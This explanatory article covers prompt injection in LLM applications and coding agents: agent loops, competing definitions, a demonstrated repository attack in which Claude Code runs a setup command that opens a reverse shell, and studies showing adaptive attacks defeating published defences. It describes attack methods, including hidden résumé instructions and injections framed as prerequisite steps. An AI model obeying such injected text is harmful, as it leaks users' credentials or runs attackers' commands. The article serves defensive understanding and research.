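# Prompt injection: why it is ranked the top LLM vulnerability and how it can lead to code execution

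## How an LLM application turns text into actions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, ranks it first among the risks of LLM applications. The effects range from a slanted answer to an attacker's commands running on somebody's laptop. A language model can only write text, so whether those commands run depends mostly on the ordinary software around the model.

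### Tokens in, tokens out

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word, word fragment or punctuation mark in a fixed vocabulary. Software converts text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and the software converts those back into text. Engineers call this cycle inference. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI employee, describes it in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, the company's program that uses a model to read and edit source code. During inference the model only produces tokens, and it cannot open files, send email or connect to a network by itself.

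Chat models still just "continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a developers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then train it further on conversations. They write out each conversation as one long sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each message starts and who is speaking. These markers are conventions that vary between models. The chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's.

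Many of these formats end the input with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. If the developer leaves that marker out, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. (This is a good test of whether one has understood the machinery. From the model's side, the user's words and its own reply are stretches of the same sequence, and the markers are what tell them apart.)

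### One sequence for instructions and data

The context window is the single sequence of text, containing both instructions and data, that the application assembles and the model reads before it answers. Bolin uses the term for the maximum number of tokens that one inference call can hold, including input and output, but in practice people use it for both the space and its contents.

A furniture shop might use an LLM assistant to summarise customer support tickets. In the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, the developer tells the model to summarise the ticket in two sentences and rate its priority as low, normal or high. An employee asks for a summary of ticket 4812, and the application retrieves the customer's message from a database. The customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg, that nobody returned Monday's phone call, and that a replacement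 has to come before the 14th. The application joins the system prompt, the request and the customer's message, puts markers around them and sends the result to the model. The model returns a summary with the priority "high", which the application shows the employee.

The developer, the employee and the customer each wrote part of that context window. The first two work for the shop, but the customer is a stranger who could have typed anything into the complaint form, and the application would still have added it to the context window.

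Real formats have more parts. In the format OpenAI has published for its openly available gpt-oss models, a whole conversation becomes one string. It starts with a system message, which contains details such as the current date. Next comes a developer message, which contains a list of tools and what most people mean by "system prompt". The user's message, the model's earlier output and anything that tools have returned come after that. Every message has a role, and when instructions conflict, the roles take priority in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

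If the ticket assistant fetched the complaint through a tool, the customer's words would have the lowest rank. If the application pasted them into the employee's message, they would have the employee's rank, because the role applies to the whole message regardless of who wrote the words in it. In either case, the model itself applies the ranking as it generates text, with no separate program to enforce it.

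Codex adds still more text before the user's own line. Bolin lists a message about permissions, optional instructions from a configuration file, further instructions from several places, and a note of the current folder and the user's shell (explained below). Someone who types ten words into Codex writes a small part of what the model reads, and usually doesn't look at the rest.

### The agent loop

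The ticket assistant so far produces text for a person to read. Suppose the shop now wants it to fetch tickets and set their priority by itself. The model cannot touch the database, so the developer supplies tools, and the model asks for them by means of a tool call: structured output that the surrounding program carries out as an action. A program that lets a model make tool calls in a loop until a task is done is an agent. With two invented tools, `get_ticket` and `set_priority`, the loop runs like this:

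1. The application sends the context window, which now includes a list of the tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in plain English and the parameters the tool accepts.
2. The model writes a short piece of JSON (a text format for structured data) that names `get_ticket` and the number 4812, and then it stops.
3. The application parses the JSON, finds the function of that name and runs it. This is ordinary code that the developer wrote, and it queries the database.
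4. The application appends the result, here the customer's message, to the context window and sends the whole sequence to the model again.
5. The model writes a second call, to `set_priority` with the value "high". The application runs that one too and returns a confirmation. This time the model writes a summary with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the same procedure as a loop. As long as each response indicates that the model stopped to use a tool, the application runs the tool, sends back the result and calls the model again. The model receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code.

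In the gpt-oss format, the model signals a tool call by ending its output with a special token, and the inference software should stop generating when that token appears. In OpenAI's example, the model addresses a message to a weather function, giving the location San Francisco. The program's answer, that it is sunny and 20 degrees, goes into the sequence as another message, and the model continues from there.

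Bolin's example is more relevant to code execution. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first makes a tool call with a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the file's text to the context window and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a tool's output stays in the context through later calls until the prompt grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

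An agent's closing message to the user may matter less than the changes it makes. Bolin points out that the main output of a software agent is often the code it writes or changes on the user's machine. Similarly, the new priority that the ticket agent set stays in the database whether or not anyone reads the summary.

### Interpreters, shells and permissions

`set_priority` only sets a ticket's priority, so if the model calls it wrongly, a ticket ends up with the wrong priority. Other tools accept much more general input, and two old kinds of program are relevant to them.

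Python is a programming language that normally runs through an interpreter, a program that reads source code and executes it directly. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a Python tool. The model writes code, and the tool executes it in a session that keeps its state between calls. The tool then returns the output, or a notice if the code ran past the 120-second limit. The model therefore writes the program itself, whereas with `get_ticket` it only fills in a number and the developer has already decided what happens to it.

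A shell is a program that takes text commands and has the operating system carry them out. The commands can list a folder, delete a file, download something or start another program. Codex has a shell tool that takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Anthropic publishes definitions for a shell tool and a file editor, among others, and has trained Claude on them to make its calls more reliable. Neither a shell nor an interpreter can detect where its input came from, so a command has the same effect whether a programmer typed it or a model produced it after reading a stranger's message.

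How much a command can do depends on its permissions. The operating system runs each program as a process under a user's account, and by default the process can do whatever that user can do. When a software developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent and every command it launches can open the developer's files, which often include saved passwords and the keys for logging in to a company's servers. The operating system treats these actions as the developer's own and does not check whether the developer wanted a particular file opened.

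A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach, so a command that tries to go further fails. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox and also describes the sandbox in the model's context window, including file permissions, network access, writable folders, and when to ask the user for approval. This description helps the model avoid commands that would fail, but it is only text, so the software that launches the command has to enforce the limits.

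Bolin also says that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Users can attach other tools through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model over a common standard, the Model Context Protocol), and those tools have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore have tools that run outside the sandbox.

The effect of a tool call also depends on whose machine runs it. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. With its shell tool, the model writes the command, and the application that called the model has to execute it. The same line of code might delete files in a provider's temporary environment or on the user's laptop.

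### What RCE, CVE and CVSS stand for

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker gets code of their choice to run on a victim's machine without needing physical access to it or an account on it. A user who asks an agent to run a script has not suffered RCE, even if the script causes harm. The attacker's code starts with the permissions of the process that ran it, inside that process's sandbox if it has one.

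Security researchers track such flaws by their CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, each of which identifies one disclosed vulnerability in a public catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Authorised organisations assign the numbers. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, and the organisation closest to the product gets the first chance to assign. The rules mention artificial intelligence only to say that the type of technology must not be the sole ground for a decision, so a flaw in an LLM application qualifies on the same terms as one in other software. They also advise against assigning numbers for products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in a company's private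 ticket assistant would normally not appear in the catalogue.

A CVE number identifies a known flaw, whether or not anyone has attacked it. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, though trackers disagree slightly on the exact figure. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the 2026 count with 48,150 for all of 2025. It also cites claims from the security firm VulnCheck that people searching for bugs with AI tools account for most of the entries and that attackers exploit a steady share of only about 1.4 percent. If those claims are right, a jump in the number of CVEs for some kind of product may reflect more intensive searching as much as worse software.

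CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, grades the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database supplies the base score, which covers the innate characteristics of a flaw but not whether attackers are using it or how much the affected machine matters to its owner. When a vendor gives no details, the database's analysts assume the worst and assign a 10.0, so a 10.0 can also mean that little is known about the flaw.

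The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to aim to score every CVE. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would add scores and other details only to entries that meet certain criteria. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. For many newer flaws, the only available score may therefore come from the organisation that published the entry, which is often the vendor.

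When a CVE describes RCE in an LLM application, some program other than the model must have executed the code. As Anthropic's guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, and the surrounding program determines whether to display, store or execute it. Suppose a ticket summary contains a line of valid Python. The line remains text if the application shows it to an employee or saves it in a database, but if the application passes it to a Python interpreter, it runs with whatever permissions the application has.

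## What counts as prompt injection

Suppose the customer with the cracked table leg adds a sentence to the complaint telling whatever software reads it to give the ticket top priority. If the model obeys, this is a prompt injection, and hardly anyone would dispute that. People disagree about many other cases, so anyone who wants to count incidents first has to decide which of them qualify.

### How the attack got its name

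In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported to OpenAI that users of an application built on GPT-3 could type instructions that overrode the developer's. He called this command injection. The Twitter user @himbodhisattva posted about the same weakness that month. The weakness became widely known only in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples and the programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its present name in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

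Willison attributes prompt injection to the way developers combine their own instructions with text from someone else. In Goodside's examples, the developer asks the model to translate whatever the user types, and the user types a request for something else.

### Instructions from a third party

In those early examples, the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier researchers had also assumed a malicious user, who either hijacks the application's task or gets it to reveal its instructions. The paper describes another attack, which it calls indirect prompt injection. If an application fetches text by itself, someone with no access to the application can leave instructions where it is likely to find them. The paper was first posted in February 2023, the month Microsoft gave its Bing search engine a chat mode that could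 read web pages.

Greshake and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and applications they built with GPT-4. The Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and let it read the page the user had open. Instructions on such a page affected the model even when a visitor could not see them. A model under injected instructions might also run further searches for evidence supporting a false claim, summarise the results wrongly, or choose only sources that supported the claim. The attacker could sometimes get this behaviour by briefly describing the goal, without spelling out the steps.

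The paper describes several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can put it on a web page and wait for a search to bring it up, or email it to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. The attacker can also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one. An assistant that both reads and sends email could pass the injection on to new victims, like a computer worm.

These were qualitative demonstrations. They show that the attacks were possible against products of early 2023, and they don't tell us how often such an attack would have succeeded. Some of the threats in the paper were also forecasts about more autonomous systems that hardly existed yet. (One phrase in it is easy to misread. Greshake and colleagues write that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code", by which they mean that the model carries out English instructions rather as a computer carries out a program.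 That is an analogy, and such an attack need not involve RCE.)

### A formal definition

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, give a formulation that they describe as standard by now. They write the context window as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$ and have the attacker look for

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \; \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))} [\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, O) = \mathrm{True}]$$

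The symbols mean the following:

- $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. For the ticket assistant these are the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of ticket 4812.
- $x$ is the attacker's text, $V$ is the model's vocabulary of tokens, and $V^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ tokens.
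- $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context window after the attacker has got $x$ into it, either in the user's message $u$ or in one of the data segments.
- $R$ is the model's response. The same context can lead to different responses, because models choose tokens with some randomness, and $R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\ldots)$ means that $R$ is one random draw from the possible ones.
- $O$ is the attacker's objective, and $\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)$ is a yes-or-no test of whether the response achieves it in violation of the application's rules.
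- $\Pr$ is the probability, over those random draws, that the test comes out as yes. The supremum, $\sup$, is the highest such probability that any choice of $x$ can reach.

For a fixed length $k$ there are only finitely many texts $x$, so the supremum is the success probability of the best attack of that length. Nobody can compute this probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, as Damianakis and Psounis point out. An experiment can only measure the attack success rate of the texts somebody thought of trying, and the best possible attack may do much better.

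In words, the definition has three conditions: an attacker wrote $x$, the model treats $x$ as an instruction with high authority, and the response breaks the rules in $s$ or goes against what the user originally wanted. The formula is looser, because $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ depends only on the response and not on how the model came to produce it. A lie in a complaint might therefore satisfy the formula, just as a command would. Each condition is doubtful in one of the hard cases below.

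### Who attacks whom

In direct injection, a user of the application types the attack, and the target is whoever built or runs the application. The attacker may want to read the system prompt or reach data that the application can access but its users can't. Because the attacker is also the user, the attack violates only the developer's rules in $s$.

In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the application reads. The furniture shop's customer, for example, never opens the ticket assistant. The victim is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual, but the company that runs the application can also be harmed.

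Greshake and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which a web page slips text into a snippet that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The injection is direct in that the text arrives in the user's own message, but indirect in that a stranger is attacking the user. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of model vendors' documents, text quoted inside a user's message has no authority, the same as a web page. But the whole message has a single role, so the model has to infer which part the user pasted.

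The difference matters to a security team because guarding against direct injection means distrusting users, while guarding against indirect injection means distrusting every document that an honest user might open, which is harder to sustain.

### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is input that makes a model break its safety rules, whether or not an application is involved. For example, a user can jailbreak a standalone model by persuading it to give instructions that its makers trained it to withhold. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably.

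Willison objected to this in a 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. He argued that confusing the two terms could lead companies to overlook a serious risk. The usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, which a company may not mind. If that company thinks prompt injection is the same thing, it may ignore that too, even when it runs an assistant with access to private data.

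OWASP has changed its position on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Its 2023 entry, *LLM01*, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Under the definition above, the two cannot be the same, because a user who gets a support bot to reveal its system prompt has broken the developer's rules but perhaps none of the model's. The next edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The 2026 edition narrows this to a subset of direct injection, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for LLM applications.

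IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls prompt injection and jailbreaking "distinct techniques", either of which can help with the other. Damianakis and Psounis treat them as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, using untrusted text to override the instructions of an application or a user. By these definitions, making a translation tool write code is only an injection. A harmful request disguised as a story and sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. Getting a shop's support bot to produce content that violates both the shop's rules and the model's safety training is both.

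Jailbreaks fit OWASP's 2025 definition, which covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour "in unintended ways" and doesn't mention overriding anything. But this broad definition groups together problems that different people have to fix. OWASP itself notes that developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in their own applications, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training.

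The definition also affects how many attacks are counted. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They left out datasets consisting only of harmful requests with no developer's rules to override, but would have included them if they had followed OWASP's 2025 wording.

### Résumés, accidents and lies

A job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, instructing any model that reads the file to recommend the candidate. When a recruiter asks the model whether the applicant is suitable, it answers yes regardless of what the rest of the résumé contains. OWASP has used versions of this case since 2023. Every definition here counts it as prompt injection, because an outsider wrote the text, the LLM application joined it to the recruiter's question, and the answer went against what the recruiter wanted. Hiding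 the text doesn't affect the classification. OWASP requires only that the model can parse the text, and Damianakis and Psounis treat hiding as a matter of delivery, separate from the injection itself.

Such cases are still awkward to count, because one has to choose between planted texts and successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Those are planted texts, and many may never have fooled a model. In two public competitions whose entries the two collected, only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions achieved their objective, though the rate for real attacks could be quite different because competitors try many bad ideas. Even if a résumé fools an employer's private screening tool, the flaw will normally get no CVE number, and the employer may never find out.

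Definitions differ on whether prompt injection requires an attacker. For example, a customer's complaint might quote a warehouse notice that tells staff to mark all deliveries from that week as urgent, and the ticket assistant might then mark the ticket as urgent, even though nobody meant to influence a model. OWASP's 2025 text counts this as indirect injection because it includes injections that are "either intentional or unintentional". The other definitions exclude it: OWASP's 2023 text describes an attacker who manipulates the model, Willison's definition concerns attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis require text written by an attacker.

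OWASP's example of an unintentional injection is less clear. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about it asks a model to improve a résumé for that job, and the model follows the instruction. The applicant triggers the injection by accident, but the company wrote the text on purpose to make other people's models act against their users' wishes. If the company counts as an attacker, the case fits the formal definition.

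Whether a prompt injection was deliberate hardly matters to an engineer, because the defect in the application is the same. Greshake and colleagues mention that retrieved text had already provoked hostile answers from chatbots by accident, which led them to ask what somebody could do deliberately. Intent matters a good deal for statistics, because accidents belong in a count of malfunctions but not in a count of attacks. An analyst who compares a count made under OWASP's 2023 wording with one made under its 2025 wording may see a rise that comes partly from the change in wording.

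The third case has an attacker but no instruction. The customer writes, falsely, that the table collapsed on a child. The assistant judges urgency from the complaint, as the developer asked, and rates the ticket as high priority. Damianakis and Psounis would exclude this case because the model treats the lie as information. Willison's requirement of joined text doesn't settle whether it counts as prompt injection, since the application joins the complaint to its instructions whether the complaint is true or false.

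OWASP's short definition could include a planted falsehood, since the shop presumably didn't intend lies to work. But other entries in OWASP's list suggest it belongs elsewhere. According to Respan, the 2026 edition has separate entries for poisoned data and for weaknesses in how an application searches for documents, and many attacks of the second kind succeed with retrieved content that contains no instructions. Analysts may therefore classify the same planted falsehood differently depending on whether they read only the definition or the whole list.

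A human clerk in the model's place might well believe the story about the child. But the clerk would find a line in the complaint that was addressed to software and demanded top priority odd, and would probably ignore it. Prompt injection in the narrow sense is the second kind of failure, in which the model follows instructions in text that it should only have read.

### A repository with ordinary setup steps

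That comparison is harder to make for a case from June 2026. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe an attack they built at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. It targets a developer who uses Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent like Codex. The developer copies an unfamiliar public repository (a project's folder of code) from GitHub and asks the agent to get the project running.

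The agent reads the setup notes, which look like those of any other project, and installs what they list. It then tries to use the project's main package, which the attackers wrote to fail until it is initialised. The error message includes the command for initialising it, and the agent runs that command, as a programmer would. The command starts a script that looks up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names and addresses. The attackers control this record, and the script runs its text as a shell command.

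In the demonstration, that command opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server that lets the attacker type further commands. These run with the developer's permissions, so the attacker can reach stored passwords and access keys. The command that opened the shell is not in the repository, and the attacker can replace it at any time by editing the directory record.

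The result is RCE, but whether the attack counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Hall and Engelbrecht call it indirect prompt injection, as does Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*. The wording of OWASP's 2023 text fits well, since it describes a model that unknowingly carries out the attacker's intentions. The attack also meets Willison's requirement of joined text, because the repository's notes and error messages enter the same context window as the developer's request.

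It is less clear whether the case meets Damianakis and Psounis's definition. An attacker wrote the setup notes and the error message, the agent acted on them, and the developer didn't want to give a stranger access to the machine. But they also say that an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and it is hard to find an overridden instruction here. The developer asked for a working project, and the attackers' steps were the documented way to get one. A human programmer who followed the same notes without reading the script would have ended up in the same position. On this narrower reading, the case is an ordinary malicious download that an agent ran.

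The narrower reading seems better for this case, at least if "prompt injection" is taken to mean a failure to keep instructions and data apart. An agent that never obeyed a command against its user's wishes would still have run the setup script, unless it also inspected what the script did. Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show what a setup command will execute, including any script it starts and anything that script downloads. This remedy has little to do with separating instructions from data. The opposing argument is that text from a stranger steered an agent into harming its user, and that a security team has little reason to care about the distinction.

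Descriptions of the case also differ on what the repository held. SecurityWeek writes that it contained "no malicious instructions or code", and Hall and Engelbrecht also say it contained no malicious code. This is a bit generous, because a script that fetches text from a stranger's record and executes it is suspicious whatever the record contains, and a careful reviewer could catch it. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident monitor entry, attributes the attack to "hidden prompts" in the repository, in a summary marked as AI-generated. Hall and Engelbrecht describe no hidden prompts, and their setup notes and error message were in plain view.

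So a dataset could list a single demonstration as injection by hidden text, injection by visible text, or an ordinary malicious download. It could also list it under excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Respan's account of that entry covers damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved. Hall and Engelbrecht report no victims and no success rate, so a count of actual harm should exclude the case. These choices now affect OWASP's ranking because, according to Respan, the 2026 edition gives a quarter of the weight to a record of incidents.

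## Why a model obeys instructions it finds in data

A clerk who reads a complaint knows that a customer wrote it because it came through the web form, while the manager's instructions came another way. A model has only the text in its context window, including any markers that label parts of that text, and the usual training gives it little practice at distinguishing an instruction it should follow from one that is merely part of a document.

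### What instruction tuning rewards

A base model is poor at following instructions because it only continues text. If the input is a request for a summary, a plausible continuation may be another request for a summary. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, further training on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. This makes such responses more probable, and after enough examples the model also follows instructions it was not trained on.

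In the standard collections of training examples, every instruction is one the model should follow. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper that proposes a defence, describes this as a core cause of prompt injection. Many examples include data to work on, but Chen and colleagues had to add their own examples to teach a model to ignore instructions inside that data. Without these additions, a model that follows every instruction it finds does as well in training as one that follows only the developer's.

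The customer's extra sentence demanding top priority therefore looks much like the instructions the ticket assistant's model was trained to follow. The tokens before it indicate that the text comes from a customer, which makes the model less likely to obey, but only to the extent that it has been trained to use those tokens.

The assistant can't ignore the complaint either, because it needs the customer's words to rate the ticket's priority. Any tokens in the context window can in principle influence the model's next action, and Damianakis and Psounis trace both the power of language models and prompt injection to this design choice. The shop wants the complaint to influence the rating as evidence, not as an order, but that distinction depends on what the text means, so punctuation can't settle it.

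### The comparison with SQL injection

Chen and colleagues compare this problem to one in early payphones, where a 2600 Hz tone signalled to the telephone exchange that a caller had hung up. The tone travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could call for free by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the same tone. Telephone companies ended this by putting the signals on a separate channel.

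Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose the furniture shop's website lets customers look up a ticket by typing its number, and the program pastes whatever they type into an SQL query. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the number early, followed by some SQL of their own. The database parses the whole string as SQL and executes the visitor's part along with the rest.

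A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, prevents this. The program first sends the database a template:

`SELECT message FROM tickets WHERE number = ?`

The database parses the template and fixes the query as one look-up in one table under one condition. The typed text arrives separately, as the value for the question mark, and the database can only compare it with the stored ticket numbers. If a visitor types valid SQL, the search returns nothing because no ticket has that number, so the attack fails without anyone having to recognise it.

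David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He noticed that many colleagues who know web security assume the two attacks are alike, and he considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. In a database, instructions are things the engine does, and data is what it stores or uses while doing them. In an LLM, "there is only ever 'next token'", and there is no earlier stage in which the model could parse a template before the data arrives.

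David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The shop's customer has no access to the ticket database, but the ticket agent does, so a complaint that gets the agent to change a priority lets the customer use the agent's access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable" and thinks a developer should plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

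The two comparisons are compatible. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, lists OWASP's prompt injection entry under a heading that covers both instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks. Chen and colleagues call prompt injection another instance of the old pattern of mixing control and data. Chen and colleagues and David C agree about the cause but disagree about whether anyone can give a model separate channels for control and data.

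### Attempts to build a second channel

Chen and colleagues tried to build the equivalent of a parameterised query. In their system, StruQ, the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. A front end written in ordinary code joins them with reserved separator tokens and removes anything in the data that could pass for a separator. This makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request, which is otherwise a strong attack.

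They then tuned a base model on two kinds of examples. Normal examples have an instruction before the separator, and the correct response obeys it. The others add an extra instruction after the separator, which the correct response ignores.

The front end works rather like a parameterised query, because it is ordinary code and no wording in the data can stop it from deleting a token. But the model still receives a single sequence, and its tendency to ignore instructions after the separator is only learned. In tests of StruQ on two openly available models, Llama and Mistral, every type of hand-written attack succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. Attacks that search automatically for effective wording succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate of one such method from 97 percent to 9 percent, but cut another's only from 97 percent to 58 percent. Chen and colleagues say the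 system is not yet fully secure.

SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, pursue the same aim with a different training method, preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two responses to the same input more probable than the worse. Here the better response ignores the injected instruction. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy also pursues this aim, and extends StruQ's two levels to several, as in the ranking of roles in the gpt-oss format.

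Some defences change the model's input rather than the model itself. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is also the last thing in the context window. Detection filters are separate classifiers, usually small language models, that check inputs or outputs and block text they classify as unsafe. The crudest filter is a list of forbidden phrases, and David C advises against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

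### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. By VentureBeat's count, it has 97 tasks, which an agent carries out with simulated tools such as a calendar, a cloud drive and a Slack workspace. Some of the tool results contain an injected instruction to do something else, such as delete a file. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. AgentDojo includes ready-made attacks, and researchers can add their own.

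The choice between the two turns out to matter enormously. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used adaptive attacks, which work as a loop: propose some attack texts, observe how the defended system responds, score the results, and use the scores to write the next batch. They ran the loop in four ways:

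- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes of token would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains one model to write attacks against another and rewards it for successes.
- Search methods keep a population of attack texts, have a language model vary them, and retain the best.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

On AgentDojo, the ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 percent with the ready-made attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive search. StruQ was tested on a simpler task, in which the attacker tries to make the model output a fixed phrase, and the adaptive attack succeeded every time. Three of the four detection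 filters let through more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent.

A typical successful text presented the attacker's action as a step that had to come before the user's task, and the texts rarely seemed to oppose the user. Repeating the user's task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, does little to stop this because the extra step seems to serve that task. Several texts that got past filters read like ordinary office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block much real office policy.

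Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. MELON, another of the twelve, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of how it works, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge.

These numbers are not forecasts, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing a web page would not normally get. They also warn that their figures are not comparable between defences. Their results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of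 cases and the human competitors collectively in all of them, so even a good automated attack can miss weaknesses.

A smaller study from April 2026 points the same way. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them by direct injection, ten attempts to a round. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. After 25 rounds, the defended versions had leaked at most a part of what the attacker wanted. With more rounds, every defence that relied on a model gave way:

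| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of inputs | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Written order of priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

(The written order of priority was only a statement in the prompt, so this was not a test of instruction-hierarchy training.)

One defence, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, withstood 15,000 attacks. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. The result is also weaker than it sounds, because the scoring counts a secret as leaked only if it appears verbatim, which is what the filter blocks. A secret revealed in altered form would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak.

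OpenAI has since built adaptive attacks into its training. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI rewards for breaking other models, while it rewards those models for resisting and still finishing their tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. One attack it discovered early on, which imitates the target model's own reasoning, worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time and on the later GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in only 0.05 percent of attempts. This is progress, but OpenAI trained the newer model on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low success rate for GPT-Red in particular is to be expected.

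### Rates in the system cards

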